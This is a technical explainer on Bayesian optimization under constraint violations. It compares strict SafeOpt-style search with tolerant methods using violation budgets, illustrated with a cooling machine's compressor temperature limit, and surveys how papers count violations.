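# Bayesian optimization with a limited tolerance for constraint violations

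## What does strict safety demand of each trial?

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best setting of a system when each test takes time, costs money or causes wear. A computer fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting, which the operator tests on the real system. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's roots to 1964 and its first use on a robot to 2007, and reviews 110 studies that applied it to hardware. Many such systems have limits that a test can break, for example by overheating a motor or crashing a vehicle. Strict or "safe" versions of the method forbid any trial that may break a limit. Other versions don't restrict violations during the search, and a family of methods between the two accepts some violations but caps their size,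 number, rate or growth.

*VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021), for example, tunes a simulated vapor compression system, the circuit of compressor, condenser, expansion valve and evaporator inside an air conditioner. A setting x consists of three numbers: the valve position (200 to 300 counts), the indoor fan speed (300 to 400 rpm) and the outdoor fan speed (500 to 800 rpm). The objective f(x), to be minimized, is the system's electrical power draw once it has settled. The refrigerant must leave the compressor at no more than 331 K, about 58 °C, because excessive heat breaks down the oil, wears the parts and often comes with pressures that fatigue the metal. A trial is therefore safe when g(x) = T(x) − 331 ≤ 0, where T(x) is the settled discharge temperature in kelvin.

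Each trial consists of setting the three numbers, waiting for the power to settle, and recording power and temperature. Neither f nor g has a simple formula (the simulator alone contains 12,114 differential equations), so the search has to estimate both from trials. It starts from 280 counts, 380 rpm and 700 rpm, which experience had shown to keep the temperature under the limit.

### The model and the loop

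The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its ingredients are a prior mean, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two settings. For common kernels the covariance falls with distance, which encodes the assumption that similar fan speeds produce similar temperatures. After some trials with measured values y, the model's prediction at any setting x is a normal distribution. With a zero prior mean, its mean and variance are

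μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the covariances among the settings already tried, k(x) holds the covariances between x and each of them, I is the identity matrix and τ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of past readings. The variance does not contain y, so for a fixed kernel the model's uncertainty depends on where the trials were, not on their readings. It is small near past trials and rises to its prior value far from them.

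The cooling machine needs two such models, one for power with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and one for the temperature excess with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g. Each model gives confidence bounds at the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. For example, the upper bound on the constraint is u_g(x) = μ_g(x) + βσ_g(x).

The search then repeats a cycle until the trials run out or progress stops. The computer fits the models to all trials so far and scores every candidate setting. The operator runs a trial at the highest-scoring one and adds the result to the data. Scoring requires only computation, so the machine itself runs once per cycle. When there is no constraint, a simple score favors the setting with the lowest μ_f(x) − βσ_f(x). That value is low where the model predicts little power and also where its prediction is very uncertain, so the search divides its trials between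 promising and unfamiliar settings.

### Constrained expected improvement

A search without a limit on violations can fold the constraint into the score. Let f_best be the lowest power so far at a safe setting. A trial at x improves on it by max{0, f_best − f(x)}, and the improvement counts only if x turns out to be safe. Constrained expected improvement is the expected value of the improvement with unsafe outcomes set to zero. If the models for f and g are independent, it splits into two factors:

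CEI(x) = Φ(−μ_g(x)/σ_g(x)) × [(f_best − μ_f(x)) Φ(z) + σ_f(x) φ(z)], with z = (f_best − μ_f(x))/σ_f(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The factor in front is the probability that x is safe, and the bracket is the expected gain in power. With several independent constraints, the score has one such probability factor for each. Stenger and colleagues cite versions of this score from 2014, and note that it needs one feasible setting to start from and must be modified when measurements are noisy.

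The expected gain is multiplied by the probability that the setting is safe. Suppose the model predicts a saving of 100 watts at a setting with a 50% chance of overheating, and a saving of 20 watts at a setting that is 99% safe. The scores are 50 and 19.8, so the search tries the riskier setting. It would make the same choice if the likely excess were one kelvin or thirty, because the formula ignores the size of a violation. This is acceptable if only the final answer has to be safe, which is the usual goal of constrained Bayesian optimization.

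### The SafeOpt rule

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it can certify as safe from the data so far, instead of discounting risky ones. In its original form, one function served as both objective and constraint. For example, the algorithm searched for the film recommendation or pattern of spinal stimulation with the highest score, and each one it tried had to score above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated the objective from the constraints, because a robot controller can track its target well while overshooting and breaking a limit on its inputs.

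In its simplest form the test is

u_g(x) = μ_g(x) + βσ_g(x) ≤ 0

and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses the same form, with one such inequality for each constraint. Take two settings of the cooling machine at which the model predicts 328 K, three kelvin under the limit. If the standard deviation is 1 K at one of them and β is 2, the upper bound is 330 K and the trial may go ahead. If the standard deviation is 2 K at the other, the upper bound is 332 K and SafeOpt excludes it, although the model gives it a 93% chance of being safe. Constrained expected improvement would hardly mark it down. For a single constraint, the test with β = 2 amounts to a minimum probability of safety of about 97.7%, so the two methods can share exactly the same model and differ only in what they do with it.

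The test certifies nothing before there are data. Under a prior with mean zero, the upper bound is βσ_g(x), which is positive everywhere. This is why strict methods need a seed, at least one setting that the operator already knows to be safe, as *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains. From there the certified set grows outward. The original SafeOpt used a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which g can change between settings. If x′ is in the certified set, then every x with

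u_g(x′) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0

joins it, where d is the distance between the two settings. Suppose the discharge temperature changes by at most 0.1 K for each rpm of the outdoor fan, and a trial at 700 rpm puts its upper bound at 327 K. There are four kelvin to spare, so all speeds within 40 rpm are safe. If a trial at 660 rpm then gives an upper bound of 328.5 K, the certified range extends another 25 rpm, to 635. The steps shorten as the temperature nears the limit.

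SafeOpt's next trial is the setting with the widest confidence interval among two groups within the certified set, the possible optima and the expanders. Possible optima are settings whose lower bound on f is no higher than the smallest upper bound on f in the certified set. Expanders are settings where a favorable reading of g would certify at least one new setting. Some trials therefore go to settings that use a lot of power, only because they lie at the edge of the certified set and might enlarge it. A search that always tries the most promising certified setting can miss these edge settings. When Sui and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, the greedier search sometimes got stuck at a local optimum and did worse on average.

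Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the Lipschitz constant, which operators in practice have to guess, and certified settings by the confidence bound alone, with β = 2. To find expanders, they added a hypothetical best-case reading at a setting, refitted the model and counted how many new settings would pass. In a later test, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a small commercial quadrotor over 30 flights, each with a one-metre change of position. The search range deliberately included gains certain to crash the vehicle, but no flight fell below the safety threshold. The test shows the rule working outside a simulator, though one vehicle and 30 flights provide little evidence about rare failures.

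### What the guarantee rests on

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe and the search can identify, after a finite number of trials, a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The operator chooses the failure probability δ. The proof of safety is short. If the true g lies between its confidence bounds at every setting and after every trial, then g is at or below zero wherever its upper bound is. It is harder to make the bounds wide enough to contain g throughout, and doing so requires several assumptions.

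The main one concerns the smoothness of the unknown function. Its norm, in the space of functions that the kernel generates, must not exceed a known number N. Roughly, N limits how large and how irregular the function can be for that kernel. The noise must also have a known bound (on its size in the original proof, on its spread in later ones), and the seed must really be safe. The original algorithm needs the Lipschitz constant as well. In the version of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the multiple that makes the bounds valid is

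β = N + 4τ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where τ now bounds the spread of the noise and γ is the largest amount of information that the measurements so far could have carried about the functions. Nothing in this result treats g as random. An adversary could pick it, so long as its norm stays within N.

The required width depends heavily on the proof. The 2015 paper used β² = 2N + 300γ ln³(t/δ) at trial t, where N bounds the squared norm. With N = γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, the width is about 211 standard deviations, and almost no setting could be certified safe with bounds that wide. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) instead assumes that f and g are random draws from the Gaussian process. For a grid of 2,500 settings, with the same δ and t, its formula gives about 5.8 standard deviations.

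Practitioners mostly set β to 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues observe that such fixed values often void the formal guarantee, though they may still produce cautious behavior. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If 30 trials all only just passed the safety test with β = 2, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about one half. This case is pessimistic because many trials in real runs pass the test comfortably, but it helps explain why strict methods sometimes violate constraints in practice.

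The norm bound N is an awkward assumption because an operator cannot measure it on a cooling machine. The kernel must also be correct, including its lengthscale, the distance over which function values stay similar. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix these quantities before the first trial, since refitting the kernel during the run may give bounds that no longer contain the true function. Fixing them preserves the logic of the proof, but it requires prior knowledge that the operator does not have if the system is truly unknown.

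### The best setting within reach

Even when every assumption holds, SafeOpt does not promise the best safe setting. Its benchmark is the best setting that a careful search could reach from the seed. Suppose the search can learn g only to within an error ε. From a set S of certified settings, one step of reasoning adds every x for which some x′ in S satisfies

g(x′) + ε + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0

Repeating the step until it adds no new settings gives the reachable set, and the benchmark is the lowest value of f in that set. The number of trials in the guarantee grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error requires at least four times as many trials. If the best setting lies in a safe region that unsafe settings cut off from the seed, a search of this kind may never reach it.

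The safety guarantee still holds without the Lipschitz constant, but Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that it becomes hard to prove that the search explores everything it could reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead uses the Gaussian process to define the reachable set as the settings that can be reached safely from the seed under all well-behaved functions in the model. Current work still depends on the starting point. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune antennas in simulated mobile networks; on a real network, testing one setting might take up to a day. They warn that a poorly placed seed and conservative bounds can leave the search at the best point of a small region, so they start the model with data from a similar antenna.

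The benchmark also affects how researchers measure performance. Regret is the gap in the objective between the trials made and the best safe setting. Some papers report the gap for the best trial so far, and others add up the gaps over all trials. The total matters when the machine is in service during the search. Sui and colleagues measured the best trial against the reachable optimum. On their random functions, an ordinary search with no safety rule ended with negative regret because it found settings better than any that could be reached safely, and it made unsafe trials on the way.

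SafeOpt comes with no bound on the summed regret. Amani and colleagues gave one for a different strict algorithm, which first runs random trials inside the seed set and then always picks the most promising certified setting. They measure regret against the best setting whose constraint value is at most −ε, even if it can't be reached step by step. Such a setting passes the test once its uncertainty is small enough that 2βσ_g(x) ≤ ε. The mean can lie above the true value by at most βσ_g, and the upper bound adds another βσ_g, so the margin ε covers both. This condition is demanding because trials near the seed have to estimate the temperature precisely at a setting the machine has never run.

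### From a zero budget to an unlimited one

Xu and colleagues place strict and unrestricted search on one scale. They assign each violation a cost that depends on its size, written c, and require the total over T trials to stay within a budget B:

c(max{g(x₁), 0}) + … + c(max{g(x_T), 0}) ≤ B

Safe trials use none of the violation budget B. If B = 0 and every violation counts against the budget, no trial may violate a constraint, and the problem resembles safe Bayesian optimization. If B is unlimited, it becomes the ordinary constrained problem, in which only the final setting has to be safe.

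A search with a zero budget only partly resembles SafeOpt, because the budget determines which trials are allowed but not how the search chooses among them. SafeOpt runs some trials solely to enlarge the certified set, whereas a search that maximizes constrained expected improvement under a zero budget goes to the edge of the set only where the model predicts a saving in power.

Neither end of the scale suits the cooling machine well. Xu and colleagues judge that exceeding the temperature limit slightly for a short time does little harm, while exceeding it by a lot can damage the insulation of the motor windings, even if only briefly. An operator who accepts that judgment has reason to set a budget above zero and to make large violations use up much more of it than small ones.

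## What can be found only by risking an unsafe trial?

A violation budget above zero is useful only if risky trials can lead to something that safe trials cannot. The clearest case is a good setting in a separate safe region, with unsafe settings between that region and the seed.

### Two regions and a gap

Suppose the cooling machine had a single control, x, that runs from 0 to 1. Settings from 0 to 0.4 keep the discharge temperature under its limit, settings between 0.4 and 0.6 exceed it, and settings from 0.6 to 1 are safe again. The lowest power is 1,000 watts in the near safe region and 900 watts in the far one, at x = 0.7. The operator knows only that x = 0.2 is safe.

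The model for g has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, where one unit stands for 5 K. Its kernel is the squared exponential, a common choice:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)), with lengthscale ℓ = 0.1

A strict search can expand to 0.4 but no further, because every valid upper bound on g is above zero just beyond that point. The nearest trial to 0.7 is then 0.3 away, and the correlation between the two settings is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. Even a reading of −1 at 0.4, five kelvin under the limit, would move the predicted mean at 0.7 only to −0.011 and leave the standard deviation at 0.9999. Three more trials at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with the same reading would change almost nothing. The prediction at 0.7 is essentially the prior, so with β = 2 the upper bound is about 2. A strict search therefore never tries 0.7, but a rule that requires only a 50% chance of safety allows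 it.

Both verdicts depend on the prior mean, because far from all trials the model has nothing else to go on:

| Prior mean of g | Upper bound (β = 2) | Chance of safety | Strict test | 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −0.5 | 99.4% | allows | allows |
| −1 | 1 | 84.1% | excludes | allows |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | excludes | just allows |
| 1 | 3 | 15.9% | excludes | excludes |

With a prior mean of zero, small differences in the readings can decide whether the 50% rule allows an untested setting. For example, a temperature rising toward its limit might give readings of −0.8, −0.8, −0.5 and 0 at the four settings from 0.1 to 0.4. These readings lower the chance that 0.7 is safe to 49.8%, so the rule excludes that setting. A tolerant search therefore explores untested settings only if its prior is optimistic enough or its threshold is low enough.

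Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. For any kernel whose correlation fades with distance, no setting beyond a certain radius of the past trials can pass the strict test, however the search picks its trials. The exception is a prior under which every untried setting already passes, as in the first row of the table, a case they dismiss as of no interest for safe learning. Their example has ten trials, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a rougher kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.126. This gives a radius of 0.563, but the two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart.

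More trials extend the radius very slowly. For the squared-exponential kernel above, with the same noise, their formula gives a radius of 0.35 after ten trials and 0.41 after a hundred. These are worst-case figures, and Li and colleagues observe that the certified region is smaller in practice.

SafeOpt gets stuck in one safe region in an example from *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic oscillations. The safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the global minimum is at 14. Starting in the lower range, SafeOpt safely finds the best setting there but never reaches the upper range. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) reports a similar failure for several algorithms. From one set of starting points, none of them left its local safe region at any safety threshold. With more varied starting points, one evolutionary method found the global optimum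 even though the safe regions were disconnected.

### Why a strict search cannot cross

Two machines, P and Q, could have the same power and temperature at every setting from 0 to 0.4. On P, the far region is safe and contains the 900-watt setting, while on Q every setting above 0.4 overheats the compressor. Trials from 0 to 0.4 can't distinguish the two machines, so a better kernel or a cleverer rule would not remove the obstacle.

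A search that starts at 0.2 gets readings from the same distribution on P and Q until its first trial above 0.4, so it makes the same choices with the same probabilities up to and including that trial. It is therefore equally likely to go above 0.4 on either machine. On Q, any trial above 0.4 is a violation. If the search must keep the chance of any violation at or below δ on both machines, its chance of ever going above 0.4 is at most δ on Q, and therefore also on P.

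With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs on P stay in the near region, where every trial uses at least 100 watts more than the best safe setting. In these runs, the regret over T trials is at least 100T watts, and even the best setting found uses at least 100 watts too much. Conversely, a search with a 50% chance of reaching the far region on P has at least a 50% chance of a violation on Q.

The argument holds only approximately for the squared-exponential kernel, because two functions generated by this kernel cannot agree exactly on an interval and differ elsewhere. They can, however, nearly agree on an interval and differ substantially elsewhere. For example, adding a bump of height 2 at x = 0.7, with the shape of the kernel, raises g there from a safe −1 to an unsafe +1 but changes g at 0.4 by only 0.022. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, distinguishing these two functions by trials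 at 0.4 takes about 220 trials for a 5% chance of error either way. Few systems allow that many trials, and other pairs of functions are even harder to distinguish.

This explains why the theory of strict methods uses such a modest benchmark, the best setting within safe reach of the seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat it as the most any safe algorithm could achieve. On machine P, a strict search that meets this benchmark still misses the 900-watt setting.

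### Ways across the gap

The most direct way to reach a safe area separated from the first is to accept the risk of failure and test distant settings. In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) give their algorithm a fixed number of permitted failures. They argue that strict methods leave such an allowance unused and miss safer or better areas outside the first one. Their model has a zero prior mean and a squared-exponential kernel. While the algorithm requires more than a 50% chance of safety, it mostly stays near settings it has already tested. Once the required chance falls to 50% or below, it drops the requirement and instead weights each setting's score by its chance of being safe, so it can test distant settings.

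A risky trial does not always violate the constraint. On machine P the jump to 0.7 is safe, so it uses none of the violation budget and provides a new seed. If the reading there is −1, the strict test certifies settings from about 0.65 to 0.75, and a strict search could continue from there. On machine Q the jump violates the constraint, but a reading of +1 at 0.7 lowers the predicted chance of safety at 0.8 from 50% to 22%, which discourages a second attempt nearby.

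A search can also cross the gap slowly if the gap is shallow. Suppose the temperature between 0.4 and 0.6 never exceeds the limit by more than 1.5 K, or 0.3 units. A search that relaxes its test from u_g(x) ≤ 0 to u_g(x) ≤ 0.3 can treat the two regions as one and proceed in small steps. Every trial in the gap will violate the constraint, but by at most 1.5 K. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 method for gaps like this, where the constraint stays close to its threshold. A jump instead risks a single violation of unknown size, so the better choice depends on whether large violations or frequent ones do more damage.

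Other methods avoid the risk by using information that rules out machine Q. Li and colleagues fit one model to both the system being optimized and a related one, such as a simulator or an earlier unit from the same production line. In their two-region example, the model predicts with high confidence that the far region is safe before any trial is run there. In one of the runs of Castell Blasco and Bouton, data from a similar antenna made three separate safe regions accessible. These methods depend on the assumption that the systems are similar. If the earlier unit was machine P and the new one is Q, the model may classify settings that overheat as safe.

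*GoSafe* (2021) is designed for robots and other systems that change over time. It first learns a region in which the system can operate safely, then tests policies that might be unsafe, monitoring each trial so that a backup can take over if the system nears danger. According to Li and colleagues, it assumes that the system nears danger slowly enough for the backup to stop it in time. If it does, an unsafe setting need not cause a failure, and *GoSafe* can guarantee with high probability that it avoids failures and finds the global optimum. Such a method might suit the cooling machine if its temperature climbs slowly, but a drill bit snaps too suddenly for a backup to intervene.

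### What tolerance can gain

Reaching another region is the largest possible gain from risking an unsafe trial, because no number of safe trials can replace it. Tolerance can also speed up the search within one region. Suppose a trial in the example reads −1 and the noise is negligible. From this reading alone, the strict test with β = 2 certifies settings within 0.047 of the trial. This distance falls to 0.025 after a reading of −0.5 and to 0.005 after −0.1, so a strict search becomes very slow near the limit. With β = 1, which allows trials with an 84% chance of safety, the distance after a reading of −1 grows to 0.083. A tolerant search can also skip trials whose only purpose is to extend the certified set.

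Some of that speed is available without violations. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) presents M-SafeOpt, a strict method that limits needless expansion of the certified set. In a test with an efficacy objective and a toxicity constraint, it converged on the best region sooner than SafeOpt but learned the safe boundary less accurately. If SafeOpt is slow because it explores edges that don't matter, a better strict method may be preferable to allowing violations.

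A tolerant search can also start without the known safe setting that strict methods need. The method of Marco and colleagues, for example, uses its riskier rule until it finds a safe area, and only then starts to trade risk against safety. Finding that area may take many unsafe trials. If one setting in ten is safe and the search picks at random, it makes nine unsafe trials on average before the first safe one. A good model will do better than random picks. An operator who already has a safe setting gains nothing from being able to start without one.

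The published results don't yet separate these gains well. Marco and colleagues report lower regret for their method on several problems, but the methods they compared it with in the constrained tests also tolerated failures. The comparison therefore shows that one tolerant method used its failures better than others, but doesn't measure how much any of them gained over a search that allowed no failures.

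### Splitting the regret

An exact way to separate the gains is to split the regret in two. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*, do this for a strict search that sets the forces used to align two sections of an aircraft fuselage. Let x* be the best safe setting overall and x†_t the best setting in the certified set at trial t. Then

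f(x_t) − f(x*) = [f(x_t) − f(x†_t)] + [f(x†_t) − f(x*)]

The first bracket is the regret inside the certified set, which measures how well the search uses the settings it may try. The second bracket is the gap between the best certified setting and the true optimum, which measures how much is lost by restricting the search to that set. For a strict search, neither part is negative as long as every certified setting is safe.

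Suppose a strict search on machine P has certified the whole near region and runs a trial that uses 1,010 watts. The trial's regret is 110 watts. It uses 10 watts more than the best setting in the certified set, and the other 100 watts are the gap between that setting and the best one overall, which uses 900 watts. Further trials can reduce the 10 watts to zero, but the 100 remain. The regret theorems of Liu and colleagues bound only the part inside the certified set, so their guarantee would hold even though the search never finds the 900-watt setting.

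A tolerant search can jump to 0.7 on machine P, which uses 900 watts, 100 less than the best certified setting. In the same formula, the first bracket is then −100 and the gap is 100, so the regret is zero. After the jump, 0.7 is certified and the gap is zero for all later trials. The formula can also make an unsafe trial look better than the optimum. For example, a setting in the forbidden middle range that uses 850 watts has a regret of −50.

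In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the objective has two equal minima, and only one is safe. Averaged over five runs, the summed regret was 14.4 for a search that ignored the constraint and 82.8 for a classical strict search, but 39% of the first search's trials were unsafe. A run that settles at the unsafe minimum has almost no regret but keeps breaking the constraint. A comparison of tolerant and strict methods therefore has to report violations as well as regret.

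### When tolerance gains nothing

If the best safe setting lies in the region that a strict search can reach, the gap shrinks on its own as the certified set grows. SafeOpt then finds that setting if its parameters are correct, a condition that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) stresses. In this case, tolerating violations can reduce the number of trials but cannot improve the final answer.

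The results of Liu and colleagues fit this. In their simulation, the safe settings form one connected region. The classical strict search ended on average 0.057 above the optimum with no violations, and the unconstrained search ended 0.090 above it. BO-ACL, a method that deliberately samples near the uncertain boundary to learn it, ended 0.070 above with 31.5% of its trials unsafe. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs, so the unsafe trials brought no visible benefit. In a fuselage test with 441 possible settings, the strict search found the global minimum, an average gap of 0.072 inches between the sections, without a violation. BO-ACL broke the structural limit in 171 of 795 trials in the same test. Because BO-ACL spends trials on mapping the boundary and has no budget for violations, these results are evidence against careless sampling more than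 against a well-managed tolerance.

The loss due to strictness can also shrink over time when f and g are both linear. The safe settings then form a convex set, so there are no gaps between them. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) study this case in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. They divide the regret in a similar way and call the part due to the constraint the "regret of safety". Their algorithm has the same two phases as their 2020 method and begins with random trials in a small safe region.

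Total regret depends on the slack at the optimum, which is the distance between the optimum's constraint value and the limit. If the slack is positive and the operator knows its size, a first phase whose length grows only logarithmically with T is enough to certify the optimum. After that phase, the regret of safety is never positive, and total regret grows roughly as √T, as it would without a constraint. The length of the phase grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack makes the phase about four times as long. If the slack is zero or its size is unknown, the bound on total regret rises to about T^(2/3). For 10,000 trials, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 464 instead of 100. Even then, the average regret per trial tends to zero, whereas on machine P it stays at 100 watts. Amani and colleagues left open in 2019 whether a better algorithm could lower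 the T^(2/3) bound, so the difference may overstate how much strict safety increases regret.

Some strict methods can miss the optimum even when the safe region is connected. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) presents one that searches along one line at a time, so it can reach the optimum in one step only if the straight segment from its starting point to the optimum is safe. The paper notes that this method can fail on a U-shaped safe region where SafeOpt succeeds. In that case, switching to another strict method is an alternative to accepting violations.

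Strict trials cannot show whether there is anything to gain from risking a violation, because machines P and Q give the same results in the near region. Knowledge of the system can sometimes settle the question. If moving each control in a known direction always raises the temperature, every safe setting connects to the coolest corner of the search range through settings that are at least as cool. All safe settings then form one region, with no far region to jump to.

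## How is the cost of a violation counted?

An operator willing to risk unsafe trials has to decide how much violation to tolerate, and papers measure violation in different ways. Suppose the operator runs ten trials on the cooling machine. The discharge temperature settles 1 K below its limit in eight trials, 1 K above it in one, and 3 K above it in the other. The table scores this run by five measures. In the formulas, 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and each sum runs over the T trials.

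| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | Σ 1{g(x_t) > 0} | 2 |
| Violation rate | (1/T) Σ 1{g(x_t) > 0} | 20% |
| Cumulative violation | Σ max{g(x_t), 0} | 1 + 3 = 4 K |
| Chosen cost, here c(s) = s² | Σ c(max{g(x_t), 0}) | 1 + 9 = 10 K² |
| Signed sum | Σ g(x_t) | −8 + 1 + 3 = −4 K |

This run fails a cap of one violation but satisfies a soft constraint, which requires only that the signed sum be at most zero. The sum here is −4 K.

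Papers do not name these measures consistently. *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (Zhou and Ji, 2022) uses "cumulative constraint violation" for max{Σ g(x_t), 0}, which adds up all the values and then sets a negative total to zero. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (Guo, Zhu and Liu, 2022) uses it for Σ max{g(x_t), 0}, which sets each negative value to zero before adding. On the ten trials, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 4 K.

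### Counts and rates

A count gives every violation the same weight, whatever its size. If the two unsafe trials had each been 30 K over the limit, the number of violations would still be two, but the cumulative violation would rise from 4 K to 60 K. Counting makes sense when every failure is about equally bad. Marco and colleagues count failures when they tune a controller that balances a pole on a cart, because on a real platform someone has to reset the equipment after each unstable controller. Counting is less suitable when violations differ in severity. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives the example of a company that tests molecules on patients and wants few of the molecules to have side effects. A molecule that causes headaches would count as much as one that damages the liver.

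The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of trials. For a run of fixed length, capping the rate also caps the count, but a rate of 20% permits two violations in ten trials and 200 in a thousand. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a clinical trial of a blood-pressure drug that treats patients one after another. A violation is a result that is worse than the standard treatment's by more than a set margin, and the permitted rate is 1%. This permits no violations among 99 patients but five among 500, which could all occur in the first five patients.

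The order of the trials does not affect the final value of any of the five measures, but it can determine whether a rate or a signed sum exceeds its limit during a run that ends within it. The count, the cumulative violation and the summed cost can never fall during a run, so a run that ends within its cap was within it throughout. If the two unsafe trials come first, the cooling machine has a violation rate of 100% and a signed sum of +4 K after two trials. The signed sum returns to zero after the sixth trial and the rate falls to 20% only after the tenth, so an operator who stops the search halfway misses both targets.

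A rate limit is in fact a soft constraint on the count. A rate of at most α is the same as

Σ (1{g(x_t) > 0} − α) ≤ 0

so each safe trial earns a credit of α and each violation uses up 1 − α. At α = 20%, the eight safe trials earn 1.6 and the two violations use 1.6.

The reported rate also depends on the denominator. Marco and colleagues divide the number of safe trials by the planned number of trials (T = 100). On a ten-dimensional test problem, constrained expected improvement scored 15%, and its runs ended at the tenth failure. If the formula was applied as written, there were about 15 safe trials and 10 failures, so about 40% of the trials made were violations. A reader who took 15% as the share of completed trials that were safe would infer a violation rate of 85%.

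### A cost chosen by the operator

In *VABO*, Xu and colleagues leave the choice of the cost function c to the operator, subject to three conditions:

- c(0) = 0, so a safe trial costs nothing.
- c never decreases as the excess grows.
- c is left-continuous, which means that as the excess rises toward a value s, the cost approaches c(s).

They explain the last condition, left continuity, as ruling out jumps in the cost, but a left-continuous cost can still jump. For example, a cost that is 0 at s = 0 and 1 at every s above 0 meets the first two conditions. It is also left-continuous, because the cost just below any positive s is also 1. Under this step cost, a budget of 2 permits two violations of any size, so the violation budget becomes a failure budget. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Violation-Aware Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled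 Constraints*, keep the condition but describe it as excluding jumps "from the left".

Left continuity means that if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at 2 K, it is still 0 at exactly 2 K. This matters when a search has to convert an allowance for the next trial into a largest permitted excess, because it guarantees that the cost of that excess is within the allowance. With a squared cost, an allowance of 4 permits an excess of up to 2 K. With the step cost, an allowance of 0.5 permits no excess and an allowance of 1 permits an excess of any size, so the budget can't keep violations small.

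For the cooling machine, Xu and colleagues use c(s) = s² because they expect large violations to do disproportionate damage. They add that further experiments could tune both the temperature limit and the shape of the cost. The square is therefore an assumption about wear, and an operator may want to replace it. Their 2024 simulations use budgets of 0, 10 and 20. A budget of 10 allows one violation of about 3.2 K or ten of 1 K.

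Squaring gives small violations very little weight. An excess of E kelvin in a single trial costs E², but the same total spread evenly over n trials costs E²/n. A run in which all ten trials are 1 K over the limit has a squared cost of 10, the same as the run in the table, although it has five times as many violations. If each trial t in a run of 10,000 is 1/√t kelvin over the limit, the cumulative violation is about 199 K, but the squared cost is only 9.8.

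The same example shows that the plain sum doesn't measure how often violations occur. In *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues prove that for common kernels the cumulative violation grows more slowly than the number of trials. The average excess per trial therefore tends to zero, but violations need not become rare.

An operator who cares about both the frequency and the size of violations can use a cost function that jumps at zero, which left continuity permits. Let c(0) = 0 and c(s) = 1 + s² for every positive s, so that each violation costs a fixed 1 plus the square of its size. The ten-trial run then costs 12. Since every violation costs more than 1, a budget of 12 permits at most eleven violations, however small they are.

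A limit on the sum also allows a single violation to use the whole budget. The 2024 version therefore adds a cap on the cost of any one trial. With a squared cost and a cap of 4, no trial may exceed the limit by more than 2 K. The 3 K trial in the table has a cost of 9, so it breaks that cap even if the run stays within a total budget of 10.

### When safe trials offset violations

The signed sum is never larger than the cumulative violation, because g(x) is never larger than max{g(x), 0}. A cap on the cumulative violation therefore also caps the signed sum, but a cap on the signed sum does not cap the cumulative violation. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 trials whose constraint values alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1. The signed sum never rises above zero, but half of the trials are unsafe. The unsafe share can be even higher, since one trial 9 K under the limit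 offsets nine trials that are each 1 K over.

Whether the offset is legitimate depends on the physical system. One of Zhou and Ji's examples is a wireless transmitter with a limit on its total energy use, where energy saved in one hour is available in the next. *Primal-Dual Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Control System Online Optimization with Time-Average Constraints* (2023) likewise requires only the average value of the constraint function to meet the limit. The offset isn't legitimate for the compressor, because a trial that runs 1 K below the limit doesn't restore oil that an earlier trial broke down.

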